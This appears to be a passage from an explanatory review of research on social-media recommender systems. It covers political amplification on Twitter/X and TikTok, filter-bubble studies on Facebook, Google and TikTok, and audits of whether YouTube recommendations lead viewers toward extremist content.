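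A simple shortage of children's videos in Kyrgyz doesn't explain this pattern. Escher and colleagues found more than 1,300 hours of them on just two YouTube channels, and argue that if supply determined the results, English would dominate. But YouTube's recommendations also depend on what people watch. Russian children's videos have viewers in many countries and generate far more data, so popularity bias could produce much of the pattern without any rule about language. The researchers accept that popularity may be part of the mechanism, but don't think this would excuse the result.

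### Political sides on Twitter and X

The largest study of political bias dates from before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, analysed the company's own trial of ranked and chronological feeds. In six of the seven countries studied, ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In Britain, it amplified tweets by Conservative politicians by 176% and tweets by Labour politicians by 112%. The researchers found no evidence that it favoured extreme parties over moderate ones.

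The trial showed that the ranked feed caused the difference, but not why. Conservative politicians may have written tweets that attracted more replies, or may have had more active supporters, and a system trained on engagement would rank their tweets higher in either case.

Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, looked for an explanation in the Twitter feeds that Milli and colleagues had collected in February 2023, a few months after Musk took over. Most participants leaned left, so the researchers matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. They classified accounts by which side followed them, then counted how many participants saw each account in the ranked and chronological feeds.

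Among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, right-leaning accounts reached more people in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and left-leaning accounts reached fewer. Musk's account reached 94 of the 376 participants in the chronological feed and 179 in the ranked one. The number reached by the New York Times fell from 56 to 23.

Right-leaning accounts also posted a larger share of "agitating" tweets, meaning those likely to stir up conflict: 30% on average, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts. Musk had replied to or retweeted 99 right-leaning accounts, about twice the number expected if his attention had been unrelated to politics. After the researchers adjusted for these and other differences, such as verification and the use of links, leaning right no longer predicted a gain, but leaning left still predicted a loss.

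This weakens the idea that the ranking directly boosted right-wing accounts because of their politics. But the analysis is observational, and adjusting for attention from Musk is problematic. If the owner promotes one side and the ranking boosts the accounts he promotes, the result is still a political bias, whether or not anyone intended it.

Later studies of X also found that ranking favoured right-leaning content. Morosini and colleagues, whose AI-run accounts browsed X in November 2024, found that the ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts, compared with the chronological feed, for both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning accounts. Efstratiou and colleagues cite a separate audit with 120 sock puppets during the 2024 US election, in which right-leaning accounts gained the most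 exposure from being shown to users who did not follow them. The 2023 randomised experiment on X that tested political opinions also found more conservative content in the ranked feed.

Morosini and colleagues ran their accounts in the weeks around Donald Trump's victory, when his supporters may have been unusually active. Comparing two feeds from the same days controls for extra posts from the people an account follows, but not for extra likes and replies, which could have pushed right-leaning posts up the ranked feed. This can't easily explain every result, though, because the earlier studies covered other years and, in Twitter's own trial, other countries.

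### TikTok and the German election of 2025

TikTok's main feed consists largely of videos from accounts a user doesn't follow, so a chronological feed is a less useful baseline. Researchers studying the German election of February 2025 mostly compared each party's exposure with that of other parties or with the number of videos it uploaded.

Wengeler and colleagues, who trained their accounts by hand, found that politics made up less than 30% of what TikTok showed those accounts. A disproportionate share of the first political videos came from fan pages for the far-right Alternative für Deutschland (AfD). This may simply be because the AfD had more fan pages. Democracy Reporting International's *Scroll, Like, Deceive* identified 138 undeclared political accounts on TikTok before the election, and nearly 69% posed as AfD politicians or official AfD pages.

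In a larger audit, reported in *Digitalisiert, politisiert, polarisiert?*, Verwiebe, Philipp and colleagues (2025) used 268 sock puppets to imitate people aged 21 to 25 on TikTok, YouTube, Instagram and X. *Democracy in the feed?* (Jensen, Schrödel and Freihse, 2025) summarises the results. About 120,000 of the audit's 2.6 million videos concerned politics. For TikTok, the researchers compared each party's share of official party uploads with its share of the official party videos that appeared in the feeds. The table adds each party's share of the national vote as a second baseline.

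| Party | Share of uploads | Share of feed | Share of vote | Feed ÷ uploads | Feed ÷ vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfD (far right) | 21.5% | 37.4% | 20.8% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| The Left | 9.7% | 27.6% | 8.8% | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| BSW (left-wing, anti-immigration) | 3.1% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| SPD (centre-left) | 24.1% | 14.1% | 16.4% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Greens | 16.8% | 6.3% | 11.6% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| CDU/CSU (centre-right) | 17.1% | 4.9% | 28.5% | 0.3 | 0.2 |
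| FDP (liberal) | 7.6% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

By either baseline, TikTok favoured parties at both the left and right edges of German politics. But the puppets imitated young people, who voted differently from the electorate as a whole. In an Infratest dimap exit poll, The Left won about 25% of voters aged 18 to 24 and the AfD about 21%. The Left's share of the feed was close to its share of this age group's vote, while the AfD's was still well above.

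Audience reactions explain some of the pattern. The Left's videos received the most likes and views, and the AfD's the most comments. But the SPD appeared relatively rarely even though its videos also received many likes, views and comments. Jensen and colleagues suggest that tone may matter, since 70% of the AfD's posts, 83% of The Left's and 90% of BSW's were negative and critical. The totals also depend on the political interests the researchers gave their puppets, because TikTok responds to those interests.

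Hashtag counts are harder to interpret. The tag #afd accounted for 40% to 50% of political posts in the audit, but a post with that tag may attack the party. The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* examined about 48,000 videos and found that #afd led every day of the campaign in February, mostly because of ordinary users who supported or criticised the party.

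Weinmann, Denkovski and Giannaccini, in *Filtered for You*, reported that the political content TikTok and Instagram showed users from outside their own camp came mostly from the extreme right. For a profile interested in the SPD, the Greens and The Left, 69.5% of such videos contained AfD content. That count excludes the three left-leaning parties by definition, and the AfD posted about 44% of the remaining parties' official TikTok videos in the audit by Verwiebe and colleagues. The AfD was still over-represented against that rough baseline, but the 69.5% is based on only about two dozen videos. For a centre-right profile, the figure was 62.6%, but it included videos attacking the AfD.

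The main evidence against a general tilt to the right comes from real users. Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues analysed viewing histories donated by 624 people in *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*. Political videos made up about 5% of what these people watched in the two months before the election. Most of these videos matched the viewer's stated politics, and the researchers found no clear evidence that TikTok favoured extreme or right-wing content.

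Both sets of findings could be right. A new account gives TikTok little information, so its feed depends heavily on what other people react to, while someone with years of viewing history gets a feed closer to their own tastes. The sample of donors may also matter. DIZH (2025), a Zurich research initiative, describes what appears to be the same donation project and reports that most of its 681 participants had voted for the Greens or The Left. Such a sample is weak evidence of what AfD supporters see. In the small test by Weinmann and colleagues, 63.6% of the videos shown to the profile that favoured the AfD and BSW were political, compared with about 47% for both the left-leaning and the centre-right profiles.

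## Do recommenders enclose people in filter bubbles?

Most of the political videos in the German viewing histories matched the viewer's own politics. A filter bubble could produce that result, but so could people choosing to watch what they agree with. The American internet activist Eli Pariser popularised the term in his 2011 book *The Filter Bubble*. Posts by his conservative friends had disappeared from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from his liberal friends. Pariser argued that Facebook and Google were filtering out other points of view, and that users couldn't see it happening.

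His argument contains four claims that researchers can test separately:

1. Personalisation narrows what people see.
2. It does so more than people's own choices do.
3. The narrowing lasts.
4. It changes people's attitudes.

In *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022) distinguish a filter bubble from an echo chamber, in which people narrow what they see mainly through their own choice of friends, search terms and websites. Selective exposure is the tendency to choose political information that fits one's existing beliefs.

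Suppose Ben votes for the Democrats and reads only left-wing posts on Facebook. If all his friends are left-wing, he is in an echo chamber, and a chronological feed would look much the same. If a third of his friends' posts are conservative and the ranking hides them, he is in a filter bubble. If the feed shows him those posts but he clicks only on left-wing ones, that is selective exposure. It can also lead to a filter bubble, because the ranking uses his clicks to choose what to show him.

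### News on Facebook

Researchers can separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices only if they know what a feed left out as well as what it showed. Facebook has those records, and Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) used them in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* to study 10.1 million American users. They compared the news that users' friends shared, the news that appeared in users' feeds and the links that users clicked. Users' own choices did more than the ranking to limit how much they saw from the other political side.

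González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook*, made a similar comparison during the 2020 US election, using aggregated data on 208 million users. Conservative and liberal audiences were highly segregated. Segregation was higher for the news people saw than for the news they could have seen, and higher still for the news they engaged with. A substantial part of the news on Facebook had an exclusively conservative audience, with no liberal equivalent, and that part contained most of the misinformation identified by Meta's fact-checking partners.

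The size of the ranking's contribution depends on how researchers measure segregation. The usual index compares the audiences of the news that each side sees:

segregation = Σᵢ (cᵢ/C) sᵢ − Σᵢ (lᵢ/L) sᵢ

Here cᵢ and lᵢ are the number of times conservatives and liberals viewed item i, C and L are each side's total views, and sᵢ is the conservative share of the item's audience. The index is 0 if both sides see the same items in the same proportions and 1 if they see none of the same items.

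An "item" can be a whole website or a single article. Suppose a newspaper's website publishes two columns, one read by 80 conservatives and 20 liberals, and the other by 20 conservatives and 80 liberals. The website as a whole has 100 readers from each side, so the index is 0 when the website is the item. When each column is a separate item, the index is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36.

Sol Messing, who had worked on the 2015 study at Facebook, raised this problem in *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?* (2023), an exchange of letters in *Science*. Segregation rose after ranking when measured by website, but when measured by article it was higher overall and about the same before and after ranking. In a longer article, *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* (2023), Messing suggests that the ranking may have reduced the number of links people saw to sites such as YouTube, which carry material from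 both sides. That would raise the website-level index even if the articles people saw were no more one-sided than before.

González-Bailón and Lazer replied that the average hid opposite effects. Even when segregation was measured by article, ranking increased it in news shared by users and pages but greatly reduced it in news shared in Facebook groups. Ranking also enlarged the cluster of news with a uniformly conservative audience. It therefore narrowed some of what people saw, but not consistently, and most of the segregation was already present in the news available to them.

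However, users did not choose that pool entirely on their own, because Facebook also recommends friends, pages and groups. Both sides in the exchange accept that these suggestions may have divided people before the feed ranked any posts. Comparing available posts with displayed posts cannot detect this effect.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) measured how one-sided feeds were in the three months before late September 2020. Facebook's software estimated the politics of every adult American user, and the researchers classified pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. The median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About one user in five got more than three-quarters from like-minded sources. But these figures include non-political posts, such as a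 like-minded friend's baby photographs, and political content made up only 6.9% of the median user's feed.

### News on Google

Robertson and colleagues studied Google Search during the 2018 and 2020 US elections. Volunteers, 276 in 2018 and 459 in 2020, installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. The researchers also recorded which results people followed and which news sites they visited by any route. They scored each site by who shared it on Twitter, from −1 if only Democrats did to +1 if only Republicans did.

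| Gap between strong Republicans and strong Democrats | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News in Google's results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news sites visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

The 2020 gap in sites visited was as large as the gap between Fox News and Breitbart, a website further to the right. In both years, the news Google showed the two sides was more similar than the news they chose to read. The small differences in what Google showed them came at least partly from their ages and the words they searched for.

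This is good evidence against a political filter bubble on Google, but it is less informative about social media. Google seems to do little to tailor search results to a user's politics. Christo Wilson, one of the researchers, said his group had looked for such tailoring since 2013 and never found it (Stening, 2023, *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*). Search results also depend heavily on the query the user writes, whereas a short-video app has no query and relies almost entirely on past behaviour.

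### How a TikTok feed changes over two weeks

KInIT audited TikTok with sock-puppet accounts to test whether feeds narrow as the app learns about a user. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (Pecher, Tuna and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 68 accounts located in the United States. Most ran for 15 days in September 2025, after a day of training.

The researchers trained 32 accounts on both cooking and one divisive topic. Videos that matched the accounts' interests soon made up about 70% of their feeds, but nearly all of these were about cooking. Training the accounts on the divisive topic again after three days made almost no difference.

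Another 32 accounts trained only on a divisive topic, but they also watched and liked any cooking videos that TikTok later showed them. The table gives the total number of videos on each topic that TikTok showed to that topic's eight accounts.

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Cooking videos eventually dominated the feeds for the first three topics. TikTok showed accounts trained on anti-vaccine videos an average of only two videos about vaccines in 15 days. Pecher and colleagues doubt that popularity alone explains this, because the leading hashtags for vaccines and US politics had been used a similar number of times. TikTok may deliberately limit topics that attract misinformation, but an outside audit can't confirm this.

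After the first day, political content rose to roughly 60% to 80% of the feed, compared with about a quarter for cooking. It stayed high apart from two short periods when TikTok seemed to try out other material. Accounts trained on one side of politics mostly saw that side. Their feeds were one-sided almost from the start, and the imbalance didn't grow over the two weeks.

The last four accounts watched and liked political videos from both sides for nine days in January 2026. TikTok still showed them far more videos opposed to conservative politics than in favour of it. On a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour), their feeds moved from about −0.7 to −0.8, which would mean the opposing share rose from about 85% to 90%. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States that month may have made opposing videos more common or more popular. With only four accounts, the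 result is weak evidence of a general tilt.

### Can an account get out again?

*PersonaAct* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited the Chinese short-video platforms Bilibili, Douyin and Kuaishou with software agents modelled on two real people. The researchers recorded these people watching 1,719 videos, had software interview them about their habits, and trained a model to predict from a video's images and sound how long each person would watch it.

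On new Bilibili accounts, the agents saw a shrinking range of videos. After 800 videos, the number of categories in each run of 50 had fallen by 20% for the first agent and 40% for the second. The researchers report no comparison with an account that behaved at random, which matters because Mosnar and colleagues found that the feeds of control accounts on TikTok can also change a lot.

To test whether the accounts could escape, Zhao and colleagues let each agent watch 400 videos and then reversed its tastes for another 400. The reversed agent skipped quickly past videos that the original would have watched for a long time, and lingered on those it would have skipped. The researchers then compared the mix of categories in the two halves:

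escape potential = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M)

P and P′ are the shares of each category before and after the reversal, and M is the average of the two. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of shares is from another. The result is 0 if the shares didn't change and 1 if the feeds before and after had no category in common. A feed of nothing but comedy would score 0.31 if half of it became music, and 0.11 if only a fifth did.

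| | Bilibili | Douyin | Kuaishou |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Second agent | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.24 |

All three feeds responded to the change in behaviour, but none changed completely. On Bilibili, comedy fell from 17.5% of the first agent's feed to 6.25%, and music performances rose from outside the ten most common categories to first place. The second agent's Douyin feed barely changed. Some of each score is probably due to chance, because two samples of 400 videos from an unchanged feed would also differ a little.

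The agents were also rough copies of the two people. The second agent's predictions of viewing time were off by an average of 19 seconds, while the person it imitated watched for an average of only 22 seconds. The audit is a useful way to measure escape, but its figures for two simulated users can't rank the platforms reliably.

A feed can also stay narrower after the algorithm that narrowed it is turned off. According to a summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, some effects of the ranked feed in the 2023 experiment on X persisted after people turned it off, because they had followed new accounts while it was on.

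### Why automated accounts find stronger bubbles

KInIT's accounts responded only to content that matched their one or two interests. A person who follows politics might also watch football highlights, look up how to fix a tap, and get bored of politics after a week. This behaviour gives the recommender other topics to show.

The two kinds of study also use different baselines. The Facebook research compared people's feeds with the posts available to them, and the Google research compared search results with what people went on to read, so both could separate the platform's contribution from the user's. Audits with automated accounts usually compare an account's feed with what it showed in the first few days, or with the feed of an account with different interests. These audits therefore count any narrowing as a bubble, including narrowing that a real user would have chosen.

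Many of these audits measure topics, whereas the studies of real users mostly measure political leaning. A feed that is 80% cooking is narrow in topic, but the people in it may hold a wide range of political views. The choice of topic categories also affects the result. *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* (2025), which introduced the escape measure that Zhao and colleagues adapted, cites research finding that bubbles look stronger when the categories are more detailed.

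Some of the difference may be real, because the platforms work differently. In 2020 a Facebook feed came mainly from accounts the user followed, which limited the posts its ranking could choose from. TikTok can choose from almost everything on the app. Facebook has since added more recommended posts from strangers, so the 2020 studies may understate the effect of its ranking now.

Reviews of the research disagree about filter bubbles. Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of echo chamber research*, compared 129 studies and attributed much of the disagreement among them to their methods and to differences between countries and platforms. Studies of who interacts with whom tend to find echo chambers, while surveys and studies of what people see tend not to. *Understanding Echo Chambers in Recommender Systems*, a review of computer-science research from 2019 to early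 2025, concludes that both echo chambers and filter bubbles exist. Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards global equity in political polarization research*, call the fear that algorithms and filter bubbles will drive people to more radical content "largely unfounded". They note that surveys in 12 developed countries found that most people read fairly moderate news.

*Evolution of Filter Bubbles and Polarization in News Recommendation* (2023) used 40,000 labelled articles to simulate repeated use of a news recommender, and found that polarisation grew over time. As in the simulations of manipulation, the readers' preferences changed according to rules the researchers wrote.

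The evidence supports a weaker form of Pariser's claim about exposure. Recommenders narrow feeds, and short-video apps can do so within a day for a user with few interests. But where researchers have measured both ranking and choice, in news on Facebook and Google, people's choices account for more of the political narrowing than ranking does.

### Three months with less like-minded content

Nyhan and colleagues tested whether one-sided feeds affect attitudes. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook lowered the ranking of all content from like-minded friends, pages and groups for a random half of participants. The analysis covers 23,377 people who answered at least one survey after the presidential election.

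| Share of feed | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% |

More of the replacement content came from sources with no clear leaning than from the other side. People also saw slightly less uncivil content, and their exposure to sources that repeatedly posted misinformation fell from 0.76% of the feed to 0.55%. They partly resisted the change by becoming more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw.

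None of the eight outcomes the researchers measured changed significantly. These included how extreme people's views were, whether they believed false claims that suited their side, and affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on any outcome. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The researchers also checked 272 effects in subgroups, such as people with extreme views or very one-sided feeds, and none remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

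The experiment is strong evidence that moderately reducing like-minded content has little effect over three months, but weaker evidence that one-sided feeds never mattered. The participants had used Facebook for years, so one-sided feeds may have already had their full effect before the experiment began. Participants also still got news from television, friends and other websites, and the experiment took place during a fierce election campaign, when few people were likely to change their minds. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test increasing like-minded content, which might polarise people even if reducing it doesn't make them less polarised.

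### Twenty-three minutes of slanted videos

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did increase the slant of recommendations on a site they built to resemble YouTube. They ran four experiments on gun control and the minimum wage between 2021 and 2024, with 8,883 people in total.

In the first three experiments, everyone began with one video on the issue and then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates got one at random. For some people, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the recommendations were evenly split. Participants watched for 23 minutes on average and then answered questions about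 the policy, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The liberal share of the videos that conservatives chose was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations, about the difference that random picking would produce. For liberals, that share rose by only 6 points.

Opinions changed much less. The three experiments could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04 on the 0-to-1 score. A shift of 0.04 equals about one person in six moving one step on every five-point question. Most estimates were indistinguishable from zero. The exceptions came from the third experiment, on the minimum wage, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The second experiment covered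 the same issue and found neither effect.

Some opinions did change in 23 minutes, so the null result doesn't mean that the time was too short for anyone to be persuaded. Among moderates with slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The videos could therefore persuade people a little, even though the balance of recommendations rarely made a detectable difference. In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos, and sequences that grew more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't.

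The recommendations did not depend on anyone's viewing history, so the experiment tested a slanted feed but not one tailored to each person's tastes. The researchers also surveyed people immediately after they watched. An effect too small to detect after one sitting might fade by the next morning or build up over years of daily viewing. The researchers say they can't rule out such a build-up, and they also can't rule out larger effects in a small group of susceptible people.

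Both sets of experiments took place in the United States, as has much of this research. Falkenberg and colleagues found that about half of the 1,309 papers on political polarisation that named a country mentioned the United States. Results from there don't always hold elsewhere. Falkenberg and colleagues cite an American experiment in which leaving Facebook reduced polarisation. When the experiment was repeated in Bosnia and Herzegovina, leaving increased it, possibly because people who left had little contact with other ethnic groups offline.

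## Do recommendations lead people to extreme content?

A more serious worry than narrow feeds is that recommenders lead ordinary viewers step by step towards extreme material. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) names the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci among the first to make this argument. In 2018 she wrote in the New York Times that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century", because more extreme videos kept people watching. YouTube had said that recommendations accounted for about 70% of viewing time, so even a slight bias towards extreme videos could matter.

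Tufekci's critics argue that people who already want extreme material find it through subscriptions, searches and links on other sites, and that the recommender mostly responds to their existing interest. In that case, most viewers of extreme channels should be subscribers or arrive from elsewhere. If Tufekci is right, viewers with no previous interest should often receive and follow recommendations to those channels.

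YouTube changed its system during this dispute. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. By December it claimed that the time people spent watching such videos after recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to had fallen by 70%. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2022) reports that no outsider had checked YouTube's figures against people's actual viewing. Nearly all the recommendations in the studies below date from after the January announcement, and all come from older versions of YouTube than today's.

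### Commenters who moved to the far right

The first large study, *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019), followed people who left comments. It used more than 72 million comments on 330,925 videos from 349 channels, sorted into four groups. "Alt-right" channels promoted white supremacist ideas, and "Alt-lite" channels rejected that ideology but often voiced ideas close to it. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcasters who discussed subjects such as race and IQ. Large media channels served as a comparison.

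The researchers identified people who had commented only on the two milder groups in 2017 and looked for them again in 2018. About 12% of those they could still track had commented on an Alt-right video, compared with about 5% of those who had started with media channels. Of the people who commented on Alt-right channels in 2018, roughly 40% had earlier commented only on the milder groups. The 40% figure is higher because the milder channels had far larger audiences, so the small minority of their commenters who moved made up a large part of the Alt-right audience.

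This is good evidence that people moved, but not that recommendations were the cause. The researchers also collected over two million channel and video recommendations from YouTube between May and July 2019, and simulated a viewer who followed five in a row at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel, the simulated viewer reached an Alt-right channel about once in 25 attempts through channel recommendations, and about once in 2,000 through video recommendations. Even the second figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the 75% or more of video recommendations that led outside the 349 channels. The recommendations also didn't reflect viewing history, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues accept that they can't determine the recommender's role.

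In reply, *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019) objected to using comments at all, because few viewers comment and some do so to argue. One video by the psychologist Jordan Peterson had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments. The researchers instead labelled 816 political channels by hand and estimated how many recommendations flowed between different types. They estimated that 5.5 million more recommendations led from conspiracy channels to partisan right-wing ones, a category dominated by Fox News, than the reverse. Channels run by white nationalists received almost no recommendations.

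Ledwich and Zaitsev concluded that YouTube actively discouraged viewers from visiting extremist content, but their software had no viewing history. They thought it unlikely that YouTube treated logged-in users very differently, although this was much of what was in dispute. McCann points out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* that the result applies to people who are new to the site. Personalisation could make a difference. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* allowed for it in an experiment on far-right material on YouTube, Reddit and Gab, and found that YouTube promoted extreme content.

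### Accounts trained to be partisan

*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 sock puppets to include personalisation on a large scale. Each sock puppet watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos from one of five political positions, then recorded its homepage and followed the "up next" recommendation 20 times in a row.

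The researchers estimated each video's politics from the people who had shared it on Twitter:

slant = (R − L)/(R + L)

Here R and L are the numbers of prominent right-wing and left-wing accounts that those people followed. If they followed 80 right-wing accounts and 20 left-wing ones, the slant is 0.6, the study's threshold for classifying a video as "very right".

The recommendations generally matched the puppets' politics but hardly became more extreme. The average slant of very-right videos shown to very-right puppets rose from 0.77 to 0.79 along the trail, and the equivalent figure on the left moved from −0.75 to −0.79. An earlier version of the study, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues, 2022), reported somewhat larger changes, from 0.78 to 0.83 and from −0.80 to −0.86, and described the recommendations as "increasingly radical". The published version calls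 the increases small. Even a large increase would have been hard to interpret, because a video that only conservatives share may be an ordinary campaign speech.

For a more direct measure, the researchers used existing lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels. These channels never made up more than 2.5% of recommendations, yet over 32% of all puppets, and up to 40% of the very-right ones, came across at least one. This can happen because small chances add up over a long trail of recommendations. If each of 20 recommendations had an independent 2% chance of being problematic, the chance of seeing at least one would be 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

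The lists of "problematic" channels include white nationalists and followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory, but also socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, which in the study by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues included Joe Rogan's podcast. A puppet may therefore have encountered a problematic channel without seeing anything most people would call extremist.

Haroon and colleagues found that the increase in problematic channels was greatest among very-right puppets. Dolan (2023), in *YouTube's recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, reports on another audit from the same year, which found that YouTube drew users away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. The two results are compatible because the first audit measured where partisan accounts ended up if they kept following recommendations, while the second measured how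 quickly YouTube moved them towards the centre.

### What real viewers clicked

Chen and colleagues studied how often people follow such recommendations, using data from 1,181 Americans who installed a browser extension between July and December 2020. The extension recorded the videos they watched and the recommendations beside each one. The team used lists compiled by other researchers and campaign groups to identify 290 "extremist" channels and 322 "alternative" ones, which presented discredited views as unfairly marginalised.

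People who subscribed to the channel they were watching accounted for 55% of views of extremist videos and 61% of views of alternative ones. Including people who subscribed to a similar channel raises these figures to 85% and 93%. About half of all views of these videos came directly after a page outside YouTube, such as a search engine or another social network. This supports the rival claim less strongly than it first appears to, because outside pages also led to 42% of views of mainstream news.

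The researchers then counted "rabbit holes", applying four conditions one after another.

| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| Viewer did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
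| Viewer did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Only 1% of participants followed a path that met all four conditions and ended at an extremist channel, but this definition is strict. Someone who discovers an extremist channel through a recommendation and subscribes to it is counted at most once, even if YouTube then recommends many more of its videos. People who were open to such material may also have found and subscribed to these channels before the 2019 changes. The researchers therefore treat their figures as a minimum and don't claim that YouTube never had a radicalisation problem.

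### A real viewer and three copies

Chen and colleagues could see what people chose to watch, but not what the same people would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment designed to make that comparison.

The researchers selected 125 sequences of 120 watched videos from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, covering October 2021 to December 2022. Thirty-two sequences came from viewers of centrist news and 93 from viewers who watched far-right channels to varying degrees. Viewers of far-right channels accounted for about 1% of the available sequences, so a random selection would have included very few of them.

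For each sequence, four automated accounts watched the same first 60 videos. YouTube then had the same information about all four. For the next 60 videos, they behaved differently:

- The control bot watched what the real person had gone on to watch.
- The second bot always played the video YouTube listed as "up next".
- The third chose at random from the top 30 recommendations in the sidebar.
- The fourth chose at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

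The last three are the counterfactual bots, because they show a path the person could have taken but didn't. The researchers gave each video a partisanship score based on its channel, with positive numbers for the right, and calculated:

preference = control bot's score − counterfactual bot's score

Suppose the videos a man watched average 0.15 and those his "up next" bot watched average 0.05. The difference of 0.10 means that he went further right than YouTube's recommendations would have taken him. If the bot had averaged 0.20, the difference would be −0.05, and the recommendations would have taken him further right than he went himself. A conventional audit would record only the bot's score. Because 0.05 and 0.20 are both right of centre, an auditor might blame the recommender in either case.

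On average, all three counterfactual bots watched less partisan videos than the real people. The gap was small for centrists, whose bots stayed near the centre, and grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's history. Each extra far-right video among the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.002 to 0.003, so twenty extra videos would widen it by 0.04 to 0.06, on a scale where one standard deviation between videos is 0.08. The bots' videos also didn't become more partisan as the bots kept watching.

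Further tests looked at what happens when viewing habits change. After a burst of two to four far-right videos, real people generally went on to watch more partisan videos than their bots did, so YouTube wasn't simply overreacting to the burst. When bots trained on far-right videos switched to centrist ones, far-right recommendations largely disappeared from the sidebar after about 30 videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history.

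This is the best evidence against the claim that YouTube pushes the typical viewer towards extremes, at least since 2019. It is less decisive about people looking for extreme videos. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right, a bot choosing at random will pick one about 10% of the time, but a person who wants them can pick one every time. The experiment would show that the person had a strong preference and the recommender had a moderating effect, even though YouTube had recommended every far-right video that person watched. The person's tastes may also partly result from years of earlier recommendations, which the experiment counts as part of the preference.

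The study's 2023 preprint lists other limits. The viewing records came only from computers, the bots compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and every video on a channel got the same score. However, the bots were logged in, unlike the puppets in Haroon and colleagues' audit. The researchers found in tests that YouTube's recommendations followed viewing history differently when an account was logged out.

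### Short videos and teenagers

These results may not hold for a 14-year-old on TikTok. The browsing studies left out phones, and Chen and colleagues weighted their sample to resemble American adults. People also reach videos differently. On YouTube's website, a viewer usually sees several titles and clicks on one, while a short-video app plays videos automatically and adjusts its recommendations based on how long the user watches, whatever their reason for watching.

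The TikTok audits described earlier don't settle the question. The two tests for rabbit holes in 2021 had conflicting results. KInIT found that TikTok showed few anti-vaccine videos even to accounts trained on them, but platforms have had strong reasons to suppress that topic, so parents can't infer from this how TikTok treats self-harm, eating disorders or misogyny.

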